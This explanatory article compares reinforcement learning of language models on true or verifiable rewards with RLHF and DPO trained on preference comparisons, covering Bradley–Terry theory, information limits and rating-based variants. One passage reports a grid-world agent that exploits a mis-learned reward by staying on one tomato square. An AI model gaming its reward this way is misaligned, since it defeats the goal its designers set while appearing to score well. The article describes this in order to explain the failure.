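# Reinforcement learning with true rewards and with rewards learned from preferences: what access to the truth changes

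## Three ways to train a model, and why the true reward is expected to win

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a number called the reward measures how well the action turned out, and an update rule makes actions with high rewards more likely. In the textbook case, the reward comes from the task itself. For example, a chess program wins or loses, and each further game adds a result that was not in the existing data.

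Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after a model has learned to predict text, treating a whole response to a prompt as the action. For some prompts a program can compute the reward, because a sum has one right answer or a piece of code either passes its tests or fails them. No such program exists for most of what people ask of a chatbot. Developers then collect human judgements about which of two responses is better, train a second network to imitate those judgements, and use its scores as the reward. They could also skip the second network and train the model on the judgements directly. Researchers have found it hard to determine whether using the second network can improve on direct training, and how far it falls short of training with the true reward.

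### What the methods try to maximise

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. Researchers call the model a policy and write π(y|x) for the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before this stage of training. The true reward, r*(x, y), is the quantity the developers want to raise, whether or not anyone can compute it.

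Most of the methods share one objective, expected reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$J(r,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy favours responses that were rare under the reference policy; β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among responses on which a learned reward is still accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) evaluates every method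 using this formula with the true reward, whatever signal the method trained on.

### Practice scored by the true reward

The policy writes several responses to a prompt, a scorer with access to the true reward rates each one, and the update rule makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The process then repeats with the updated policy.

For language models, the usual version is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a checker, such as an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker, scores each response. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open family of models that introduced the name, uses a verification function as the reward in the objective above, giving 10 points for a correct response and 0 for any other. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. For the school-level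 problems, the checker extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the answer key. Training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one step.

Such a run reuses the same prompts, but each pass produces new attempts with new verdicts. In trial runs on 7,473 school-level problems, the *Tulu 3* policy went through the set about 13 times. Lambert recalls in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, that the team first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. "Verifiable" fitted better because many different programs can pass a unit test without any one of them being the true answer. The name is also apt because checkers make mistakes, and when they do, the verifiable reward differs from the true one.

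### Two routes from the same comparisons

Preference data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the better one. To get from labels to numbers, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. These chances depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the labels. The labels therefore can't reveal the constant, but this particular ambiguity is harmless because the constant doesn't change the optimal policy either.

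Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes two stages. First the developers train a reward model r_φ, typically a copy of the starting language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where y_w is the winner of a comparison and y_l the loser. The loss is small when winners outscore losers. After that the comparisons have done their work. The policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them and PPO updates the policy, in the same loop as before but with r_φ in place of the truth. No annotator reads any of the new responses.

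Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the loop with some algebra. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective has a closed form:

$$\pi_r(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each response keeps its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the total to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for text. But solving the equation for the reward gives r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and the last term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy itself:

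$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Each DPO step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order. DPO uses no separate reward model and no sampling during training, which saves a lot of computation. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, PPO against a reward model took about 28 hours on two computing nodes, and DPO took about four hours on one.

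Papers use "online" and "offline" differently for these two routes. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) calls RLHF online and DPO offline, because RLHF trains on the policy's own samples and DPO does not. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), "offline" means that the learner can no longer query the source of the preferences, so RLHF against a frozen reward model is also offline. The first usage is more convenient because it leaves a separate term, "fresh labels", for new judgements from the original source on responses that the current policy has just produced.

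### Buying fresh comparisons

A fourth set-up does collect fresh labels. In the loop described in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the current policy writes two answers to a prompt, the preference source picks the better one, and the new pair joins the data. The next round of training uses all the data gathered so far, and can either refit a reward model and run PPO or apply a DPO-style loss. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists the Claude and Llama models among the systems trained in similar rounds.

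Human annotators are slow and expensive, so some developers use another language model to make the judgments instead. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls this online AI feedback. If the goal is to match human preferences, the model's judgments are another imperfect substitute for them, but they may contain information that the fixed set of comparisons lacks.

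| Set-up | Where the reward comes from | Responses used in policy training | New labels from the source | Usual update rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (for example RLVR) | the task, or a checker | the current policy's | yes, for every attempt | PPO or a relative |
| RLHF | a reward model fitted to fixed comparisons | the current policy's | no | PPO or a relative |
| DPO | the fixed comparisons, through the policy's own probabilities | the fixed set | no | DPO loss |
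| Fresh comparisons | the preference source, pair by pair | the current policy's | yes, in rounds or continuously | either |

### Why RLHF should gain nothing from practice

Researchers in classical reinforcement learning have long known that online training beats training on a fixed log of past behaviour. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that this is not enough to expect RLHF to beat DPO, because the classical result assumes a learner that can query the ground truth during training, "in which case online RL has a clear advantage". In RLHF, the online learner queries a reward model trained on the same preference pairs that the offline learner uses directly. If the reward signal is the bottleneck, the classical gap has no obvious reason to carry over. Online training still won in their experiments,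 so its advantage in RLHF needs another explanation.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make the difficulty sharper with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. In plain words: whatever someone works out from a document, by whatever cleverness, cannot contain more about the outside world than the document did. Here the document is the set of comparisons D, and the outside world is the true reward. The reward model r̂ depends on the true reward only by way of D, so

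$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\le\;I(r^*;D)$$

where I measures how much knowing one thing narrows down the other. The same holds one step further along. The policy's samples are random draws, the scores on them are outputs of r̂, and a pile of a million scored samples therefore contains no more about r* than D did. (Both networks also start out with knowledge from earlier training, but the DPO policy can start from the same network, so that knowledge favours neither route.) Fitting the reward model can lose information and sampling cannot restore it. On this accounting DPO, which works from D itself, should do at least as well.

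With the true reward the argument does not get started, because each score depends on r* directly and does not pass through D.

Swamy and colleagues add that RLHF does not, in principle, need sampling. Writing text involves no unknown environment to explore, since the next state is just the old text plus one token. Given a reward model and unlimited computing power, one could calculate the best policy without sampling any responses. They also find little help in the usual argument for interaction, that a learner needs to see its own mistakes to recover from them, because an ordinary language model cannot take back a token once written.

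Some systems already treat labels that carry new evidence differently from labels that do not. *AERO* (2026) sends some of the policy's new pairs to the original source for labeling and has an ensemble of reward models label the pairs on which its members largely agree. The source's labels train both the policy and the reward models, while the ensemble's labels train only the policy. If the ensemble's labels also trained the reward models, those models would be learning from their own predictions.

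The inequality assumes a learner with unlimited computing power, which is a large loophole. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from the rules of its games without any human play. The rules fit on a page, so by Shannon's measure the finished program contains almost no new information, yet it plays at a superhuman level. A learner with limited computing power may have information it can't yet use, and calculation can make that information usable. So the argument rules out a reward model adding new evidence about human preferences, but the model may still make the existing evidence easier to use.

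### One prompt, four responses

A toy case shows what a model can and cannot learn in each set-up. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, with true rewards of 1 for A, 0 for B, 3 for C and −1 for D. The reference policy produces A and B 40% of the time each, and C and D 10% each. Suppose also that β is 1. Annotators have compared A with B many times but have never looked at D or at C, the best response.

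Training on the true reward finds C quickly. C turns up in about one attempt in ten, so after 30 attempts there is a 96% chance that it has been scored at least once. Its score of 3 is the highest, so training raises its probability until the policy writes C 57% of the time, as calculated from the closed form. The average true reward rises from 0.60 to 2.00.

In RLHF the reward model learns from the labels that A is worth one point more than B. Its loss contains no term for C or D. If the reward model stores one number per response, all starting at zero, training moves A to 0.5 and B to −0.5 and leaves C and D at zero. However often the policy then writes C, it gets a score of zero, because that score is still at its initial value. The finished policy writes C slightly less often than before, 9% of the time, and the average true reward reaches only 0.78.

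A real reward model is a network, and it would score C by its resemblance to A and B. If A won for being concise and C is more concise still, the model's guess about C would be right. But D may be the most concise of all, and the same guess may then score it too high. Sampling more responses can't show whether the guess is right, because every new score comes from that guess.

| Response | True reward | Reference policy | True reward, or enough fresh comparisons | RLHF or DPO on A against B (simplest case) |
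|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40% | 31% | 60% |
| B | 0 | 40% | 11% | 22% |
| C | 3 | 10% | 57% | 9% |
| D | −1 | 10% | 1% | 9% |

The DPO loss determines only the ratio of A's probability to B's here, which should be about 2.7. The policy in the last column has that ratio, but so do policies that write C or D 90% of the time and divide the rest between A and B in the same proportion. All three have the same loss. The result of training depends on the starting point and on how updating the network for one response affects the others. In the simplest case, with one adjustable number per response, gradient descent leaves the numbers for C and D unchanged and arrives at exactly the RLHF policy. Theoretical treatments usually avoid the problem by assuming that every response has some probability of being sampled for comparison, an assumption that Tang and colleagues call practically invalid.

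New comparisons can improve the learned reward without any numerical scores. When the reference policy writes two responses, 18% of the pairs contain C and a different response. C beats A in 88% of their comparisons, B in 95% and D in 98%. A single comparison reveals little about how much better C is, but as comparisons accumulate, the fitted reward differences approach the true ones, and the policy's probability of writing C approaches 57%, the same as under the true reward.

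Both successes depend on the policy producing C. If the reference policy had written C only once in a million attempts, neither the true reward nor an annotator would have had it to score for a very long time. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* makes the related criticism that standard online sampling relies on the policy's own randomness to find anything new.

### What "access to the truth" bundles together

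*Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), separates the origin of the responses from the kind of feedback attached to them. Explaining the toy case requires a slightly different division, into three things that usually come together when a learner has the true reward: the form of the label, its freshness, and its accuracy on new responses. The update rule is not one of them, since both PPO and a DPO loss can work with fresh labels.

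The form of a label is whether it gives a score or a comparison. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) observes that anyone who has the rewards can reconstruct the preferences, so preferences arguably contain less information. That is a real disadvantage, but it isn't why C was unknown. Exact scores for A and B, with C and D unrated, would have left C just as unknown.

In the example, the fourth set-up differed from RLHF and DPO in having fresh data. Fresh data also matters outside toy cases. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose developers repeatedly added batches of preference data and retrained the reward model. Each new batch improved the reward model's accuracy on that batch but did little for its accuracy on older ones, which suggests that the new comparisons held information about new conversations that the earlier data lacked.

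In principle, a reward model that scores new responses accurately doesn't need fresh labels. If it had happened to extrapolate to the right score for C, relative to the others, RLHF would have reached 57% without one new label. But extrapolation can also go badly wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a simple case in a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. In many of the comparisons, the better run visited more tomato squares, so the learned reward function gave a reward for every step onto one. The true reward function rewarded only the first visit, when the plant got its water. The trained agent stayed on a single tomato square and collected the learned reward repeatedly. This happened even though the learner was receiving fresh comparisons throughout. Its true performance fell after some batches and recovered after later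 ones, so the new labels corrected the error, but only after the policy had exploited it.

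## What a comparison reveals about the reward, and what it leaves out

Suppose two learners receive judgements on the same responses, one as scores and the other as comparisons. Neither has fresher data, so any difference in what they can learn comes from the form of the label. Using comparisons affects RLHF and DPO in the same way, because both fit the same logistic curve to the same comparisons.

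### Both right or both wrong

Comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an additive constant. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call such a reward partially identifiable, meaning that several reward functions fit the data equally well, however much data there is.

When two answers to a sum are both wrong, an annotator may still prefer the one with clearer working, and would produce the same label if both were right. Scoring with an answer key gives two zeros in the first case and two ones in the second. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that a good learner would imitate both responses in a good pair and avoid both in a bad one. DPO treats both cases the same way, raising the probability of the preferred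 response relative to the other.

A comparison and a pass/fail verdict each have two possible outcomes, so each carries at most one bit of information, but about different things. When the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, one correct verdict determines a response's reward, while one comparison shows, at best, which of two responses has the higher reward.

The unknown constant is harmless in training, but it matters to anyone who needs an absolute standard, for example to discard wrong answers or send doubtful ones to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a Bradley–Terry score is not the probability that a response is correct, and that such uses need a further calibration step. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) makes the same point about constraints. "Average safety must exceed 3" is meaningless until someone fixes the zero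 of the scale, but "safety must improve by 3 over the old policy" is meaningful because the constants cancel.

### How much one comparison tells about the gap

Comparisons do carry information about the difference between two rewards, but the amount varies enormously. Write Δ for the true gap between two responses and p = σ(Δ) for the chance that the better one wins. Let Y be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The log-probability of the label is Y log p + (1 − Y) log(1 − p). The logistic curve has slope p(1 − p), and working through the derivative with respect to Δ leaves just Y − p. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how sharply data pin down an unknown number, is the variance of that derivative:

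$$I(\Delta)=\mathrm{Var}(Y-p)=p(1-p)$$

After n independent comparisons of the same pair, the best estimate of the gap has a standard error of about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). Reducing it to 0.5 therefore takes about 4/(p(1 − p)) comparisons.

| True gap | Better response wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed | Direct ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 600 | 16 |
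| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 88,000 | 16 |

The last column is for a hypothetical rater who estimates the gap itself as a number, with a random error whose standard deviation is 2. One such rating carries 1/2² = 0.25 units of information at every gap, as much as a comparison at its most informative. This is an idealisation, because on a seven-point scale two excellent responses of different quality may both get a 7.

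When the reward gap between two responses is large, nearly all the information about its size comes from upsets, the comparisons that the weaker response wins. Upsets occur about once in 150 comparisons at a gap of 5, and about once in 22,000 at a gap of 10. At both gaps, the number of comparisons in the table yields about four upsets. Until the first upset occurs, the data are compatible with any sufficiently large gap.

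*Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) shows that the information in a comparison is at most e^(−|Δ|), where Δ is the difference in strength between the two opponents, so closely matched opponents are the most informative. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies this to reward models, using Fisher information to choose which pairs of responses to send to annotators. The best pairs are those where the annotator's choice is uncertain and the responses have very different features.

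The learner can still easily tell which of two responses is better. When their rewards differ by 10, a single comparison identifies the better one 99.995% of the time. Estimating the size of the gap takes many more comparisons.

### Why the guarantees grow exponentially with the reward range

The shortage doesn't come from the label being binary. Someone who only wanted to know how often the better response wins could estimate that frequency very precisely when it is close to 100%. The trouble starts when the learner converts the frequency into a reward. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, express the conversion as

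$$\text{error in reward}\;\approx\;\frac{\text{error in win probability}}{\text{slope of the logistic curve}}$$

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the win rate shifts the estimated gap by 0.004 near zero and by about 0.15 near 5. Near 10, the same error is over twenty times the weaker response's chance of winning. The logistic curve's slope falls by a factor of about e for each extra unit of reward gap, so a proof that must cover the worst pair includes a factor exponential in the reward range. Any other link function (the curve that turns a reward gap into a probability of preference) causes a similar problem if it has flat ends.

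The factor can be huge. In the DPO guarantee that Viano and colleagues use as their baseline, the policy's shortfall is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,R^2\,e^{4R}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where N is the number of comparisons, R the largest possible reward, C a measure of coverage, |Π| the number of policies under consideration and δ the allowed chance of failure. Raising R by one unit multiplies the comparisons needed for the same guarantee by more than 50.

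This is an upper bound, and actual training may do much better. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) proved upper and lower bounds on the error of reward estimates under the Bradley–Terry model. Only the upper bound contains the exponential factor, so their results don't show whether the factor is unavoidable.

Chen and colleagues argue that the problem is still real. Questions with one correct answer produce near-certain preferences, which imply large reward gaps. Some training schemes also compare each new response with one from the old reference policy. Suppose the old response has a reward of 0 and two new ones have rewards of 5 and 10. Both new responses beat the old one almost every time, so it takes hundreds of these comparisons to tell them apart. If an annotator compares the new responses with each other, one label identifies the better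 one with 99.3% probability. The effect of the flat part of the curve therefore depends on how the pairs are chosen, and Chen and colleagues use this to build an online algorithm without the exponential factor.

### Where the scale comes from

The Bradley–Terry model infers the gap in reward between two responses from how often annotators prefer the better one, so annotators' inconsistency sets the scale of the reward. If annotators always picked the better response, their choices would reveal the order of the responses but not the size of the gaps between them. The reward model's loss would then keep falling as the fitted gaps grew, without ever reaching a minimum.

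A lopsided vote among real annotators can mean that the reward gap Δ is large or that the difference is easy to see. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) separates the two by writing the win probability as σ(aΔ), where a measures how well the annotator perceives the difference. The labels depend only on the product aΔ. When annotators split 50–50, the two responses may be equally good, or one may be sound and the other subtly misleading, with nobody having had time to check. In the second case, each label has a full bit of entropy but may carry no information about the reward.

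If a were the same for every pair, the learned reward would be the true reward multiplied by a constant, and developers could compensate by adjusting the KL penalty. When a varies, the learned reward can even rank responses in the wrong order. Xing gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose annotators prefer the best to the middle one 60% of the time, the best to the worst 60%, and the middle to the worst 88%. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry model must fit all three percentages with one score per response, and the lopsided 88% leads it to rank the middle response first.

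Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two language models' answers. The votes departed from any single set of scores more than chance would explain (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and mixing different voters and prompts could also have produced it.

Other signals can show how strongly an annotator prefers one option, which a comparison leaves out. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the time an annotator takes to decide. In the psychological model they adopt, evidence builds up faster when one option is much better. Doubling an already large gap between the options roughly halves the average decision time but barely changes the choice, which is already nearly certain. They prove that, if the psychological model holds, adding response times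 turns an exponential dependence on the size of the reward into a polynomial one. *ResponseRank* (2025) also treats decision times as a sign of preference strength. Decision time is a noisier signal for long texts because annotators spend much of it reading.

### Trading one prompt against another

The size of a gap matters most when a model can't improve on every prompt at once. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two candidate models and three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B is better by 0.2 on each of the other two. B wins on two of the three prompts, but A has a far higher total value.

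They prove that no algorithm that sees only which response is better can always select the most preferred model, however large the dataset. In their proof, two developers agree on the better response to each of two prompts but disagree about which prompt matters more. The algorithm must choose between two models, one better on the first prompt and the other better on the second. The developers' datasets are identical, so any algorithm picks the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

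The theorem assumes that each label records the better response without noise. If the labels instead followed a Bradley–Terry model, the two developers' datasets would differ, because the developer who cared more about a prompt would choose the better response more consistently. In the medical example, the better response would win every time with a reward gap of 100 and 55% of the time with a gap of 0.2. About fifty comparisons of each pair would usually be enough to show that the medical fix outweighs the other two improvements together, but not whether it was worth 5 or 100.

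So the theorem matters in practice only if the noise in people's choices is a poor guide to importance. Whitfill and Slocum have a good argument that it is. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are almost the same, even though the medical error matters much more. They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, which is too few to compute a frequency. This point is less decisive, since a reward model can pool similar pairs.

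A checker that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure doesn't capture how much each prompt matters either. It penalizes a wrong dose and a wrong date equally unless the developer sets the weights by hand.

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgements. They reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing, and in a separate check they agreed with each other about 67% of the time. To use the amounts, the researchers changed the DPO loss, −log σ(g), where g is the reward gap implied by the policy's probabilities. Minimising that loss pushes g upwards for every pair. The new version, CDPO, minimises (g − w)², where w is the stated amount, so training favours a large gap only when the annotator stated a large amount.

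In the most direct test, annotators chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. DPO favoured the model they preferred in 83% of 401 cases, and CDPO did so in 90%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. Comparisons alone were usually enough, and the amounts helped in the minority of cases with a real trade-off.

A second experiment used a gold reward model to label a large public dataset. CDPO reached a 50% higher average gold reward than DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. However, the set-up put DPO at a disadvantage, because CDPO received the exact reward margins and DPO received only their signs. The signs also had no noise, and noise is the only feature of such labels from which a Bradley–Terry learner could have inferred the size of a gap.

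The gains were smaller with the real willingness-to-pay data. CDPO and DPO favoured the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the results were weighted by the stated amounts, CDPO led by 56.7% to 52.8%, though DPO was ahead on pairs that differed mainly in style. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, CDPO beat GPT-4 5.9% of the time and DPO did so 3.8% of the time.

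### Adding the size of the gap to the same pairs

Viano and colleagues keep the comparison and add a rating gap, s, an estimate of how much better the winner is. Their first method, RDPO, replaces the DPO loss with

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(g-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,s\right)$$

The policy now has to separate the two responses by more when the rated gap is larger. A small β₁ puts more trust in the ratings. A variant called RIPO replaces the logarithmic term with a squared error and so doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption. A third method, ML-RDPO, treats the rating as the true gap plus normally distributed noise with variance V, and adds the two kinds of evidence together:

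$$-\log\sigma(g)+\frac{(s-g)^2}{2V}$$

Because the two terms are separate, ML-RDPO can also use pairs that have no rating. Its shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\min\{e^{R}R^2,\;R^2+V\}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. With a reward range of 10 and a noise variance of 4, the minimum is 104, whereas the exponential term alone would be about 2.2 million. The reason is the one behind the constant column in the table above: a rating with steady noise is as informative about a large gap as about a small one.

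Ratings can also be wrong. For RDPO, the researchers prove a bound that depends on the smaller of the ratings' error and DPO's error, so bad ratings do no lasting harm. The guarantee requires setting β₁ according to how accurate the ratings are, which a developer may not know. In an experiment that swapped the two scores in up to 30% of pairs, performance dropped quickly as the swaps increased when β₁ was 1/40, which places strong trust in the ratings, but hardly changed when β₁ was 1/10.

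The main experiments trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a public dataset rated by an AI model and measured their win rates against GPT-4 on two benchmarks. RDPO came first in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and second or third in the rest. DPO and the other methods that used only comparisons or only ratings did worse in all six. ML-RDPO still beat DPO when half of the ratings were missing.

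These losses use only the difference between two ratings, so they treat a pair rated 7 and 6 the same as a pair rated 2 and 1. They therefore supply the missing scale but not the missing zero point. Viano and colleagues list using the individual ratings as an open problem.

### Ratings and comparisons as human judgements

Ratings look better so far because the calculations used a steady and fairly small error for the rater, but people are often poor at putting numbers on things. Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on a crowdsourcing site, each with 100 participants randomly assigned either to give numbers or to compare items in pairs. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. For two tasks with no correct answer, they counted disagreements between participants instead.

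| Task | Error, comparing directly | Error, comparing the numbers given |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |

Comparing items was more accurate than giving them numbers in every task. Giving numbers also took 1.4 to 3.6 times as long, although part of the difference may be because each comparison covers two items.

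These results limit the argument that scores must be at least as informative as comparisons because anyone can turn scores into comparisons. That argument applies the data processing inequality, and it would hold if people compared two things by first scoring each one, but Shah and colleagues conclude that they don't. A person can see that one circle is bigger than another without knowing what fraction of the box either one fills.

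Even when comparisons have a lower error per judgement, they may not give a better estimate of the underlying values, because each one yields only one bit. When the researchers pooled the answers of five participants per method, comparisons gave about half the squared error of ratings for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat lower error for piano notes. For spelling mistakes, where the two methods had been about equally noisy, ratings had a very slightly lower error. A later version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), shows that which method is more accurate depends on the two noise levels and the range of the values, but not on the number of items or judgements, so collecting more data won't change which one is better. The proven bounds are loose, and for a wide range of noise levels they don't establish which method is more accurate.

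AI judges also seem to be less reliable when they score items directly than when they compare them. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested a scale built from the pairwise judgements of five language models. The scale's rankings agreed with human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores did.

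Both methods are harder to judge on language-model responses, because there is often no right answer to measure them against. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons of the same responses and found that the two disagreed on about 60% of pairs. Most of the disagreement involved ties, where one method had a winner and the other did not. On about 14% of pairs, human annotators favored one response in their ratings and the other in their comparisons. Annotators using the same method also disagreed with each other. A fourth annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others 63% of the time.

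Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, with labels from an AI model, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. Human judges compared the results with those of a stronger model. The base model won 34% of the time, responses picked by the ratings model 39%, and those picked by the comparisons model 45%. When the judges gave ratings instead, the ratings model's picks scored 5.0 points above the base model and the comparisons model's picks 4.3 points above it. An experiment that measures success by comparisons may therefore favour methods that learned from comparisons.

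## Learning from fresh comparisons: proofs that little is lost

A learner that can collect comparisons during training can choose which pairs the annotators see and stop asking once it knows enough about the reward. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* uses this freedom to turn ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms into ones that learn from comparisons. It proves that such an algorithm needs no more interaction with its environment than it would with the true reward. The algorithm does need the comparisons as well, and most of the later work concerns how many it needs.

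### Turning comparisons into reward labels

The setting is wider than language models. An agent acts for H steps, and the record of what it saw and did is a trajectory, written τ. For a language model, the trajectory is a response. The agent never sees the reward r*(τ). An annotator shown two trajectories prefers the first with probability σ(r*(τ₁) − r*(τ₂)), where σ is a link function that the learner knows. The agent must have produced both trajectories by acting, because people may struggle to compare artificial ones such as random pixels.

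An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm runs as usual and requests a reward for each trajectory. The Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R) sits between the algorithm and the annotators and supplies that number. It starts with a set B of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and with one fixed trajectory τ₀ from a random policy. For each request it goes through these steps:

1. If it has labelled τ before, it returns the stored label.
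2. Otherwise it tests whether the remaining candidates agree about the gap between τ and τ₀:

$$\max_{r,r'\in B}\;\big[r(\tau)-r(\tau_0)\big]-\big[r'(\tau)-r'(\tau_0)\big]\;<\;2\epsilon_0$$

3. If they agree to within this tolerance, it picks any candidate and returns that candidate's gap. No annotator is involved.
4. If they disagree, annotators compare τ with τ₀ m times. The interface takes the fraction of wins and finds the reward gap r̂ that would produce it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 73 wins out of 100 give a gap of about 1.
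5. It adds r̂ to its data, keeps only the candidates whose squared errors on all the measured gaps sum to at most ε₀²/4, and returns r̂.

The four-response example from earlier shows how the interface works. The fixed response is A, which has a true reward of 1. The first time the policy writes C, the candidates differ on its reward, so annotators compare C with A. C wins 88% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 2. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the gap is about 0.1. B and D each need one such batch too. After that, the policy can write the four responses a million times without any more comparisons. Every label is too low by 1 because it measures reward relative to A, but a constant shift does no harm.

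P2R leaves exploration to the reinforcement learning algorithm and measures rewards only where the algorithm goes. A more obvious approach is to have annotators judge every trajectory the algorithm produces, but then their work grows with the amount of training, and training has to pause while they do it. Another is to learn the whole reward function before training starts, as in standard RLHF. Without a good dataset to begin with, developers must first find informative trajectories, which can be as hard as the original reinforcement learning problem.

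### Practice and comparisons as separate bills

The labels from P2R contain small errors, so the algorithm on top has to tolerate them. Suppose it finds a policy within ε of the best after C(ε, δ) episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ, even when every reward is off by up to g(ε). The paper's main theorem states that the same algorithm with P2R succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, using

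$$C(\epsilon,\delta)\ \text{episodes}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\,g(\epsilon)^2}\right)\ \text{comparisons}$$

Here Õ leaves out constants and logarithms, and α is the smallest slope of the link function over the range of possible reward gaps. The eluder dimension d of the candidate reward functions is roughly the number of times a learner can be badly wrong before it identifies the right one.

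The comparison bound follows from the steps above. The agreement test can fail only about d times, and each failure requires m comparisons. A win frequency based on m comparisons has an error of about 1/√m, and dividing by the slope makes this 1/(α√m). To keep the total squared error of d such labels within ε₀²/4, m must be about d/(α²ε₀²). Multiplying m by the d failures and substituting the paper's choice of ε₀, half of g(ε), gives the bound.

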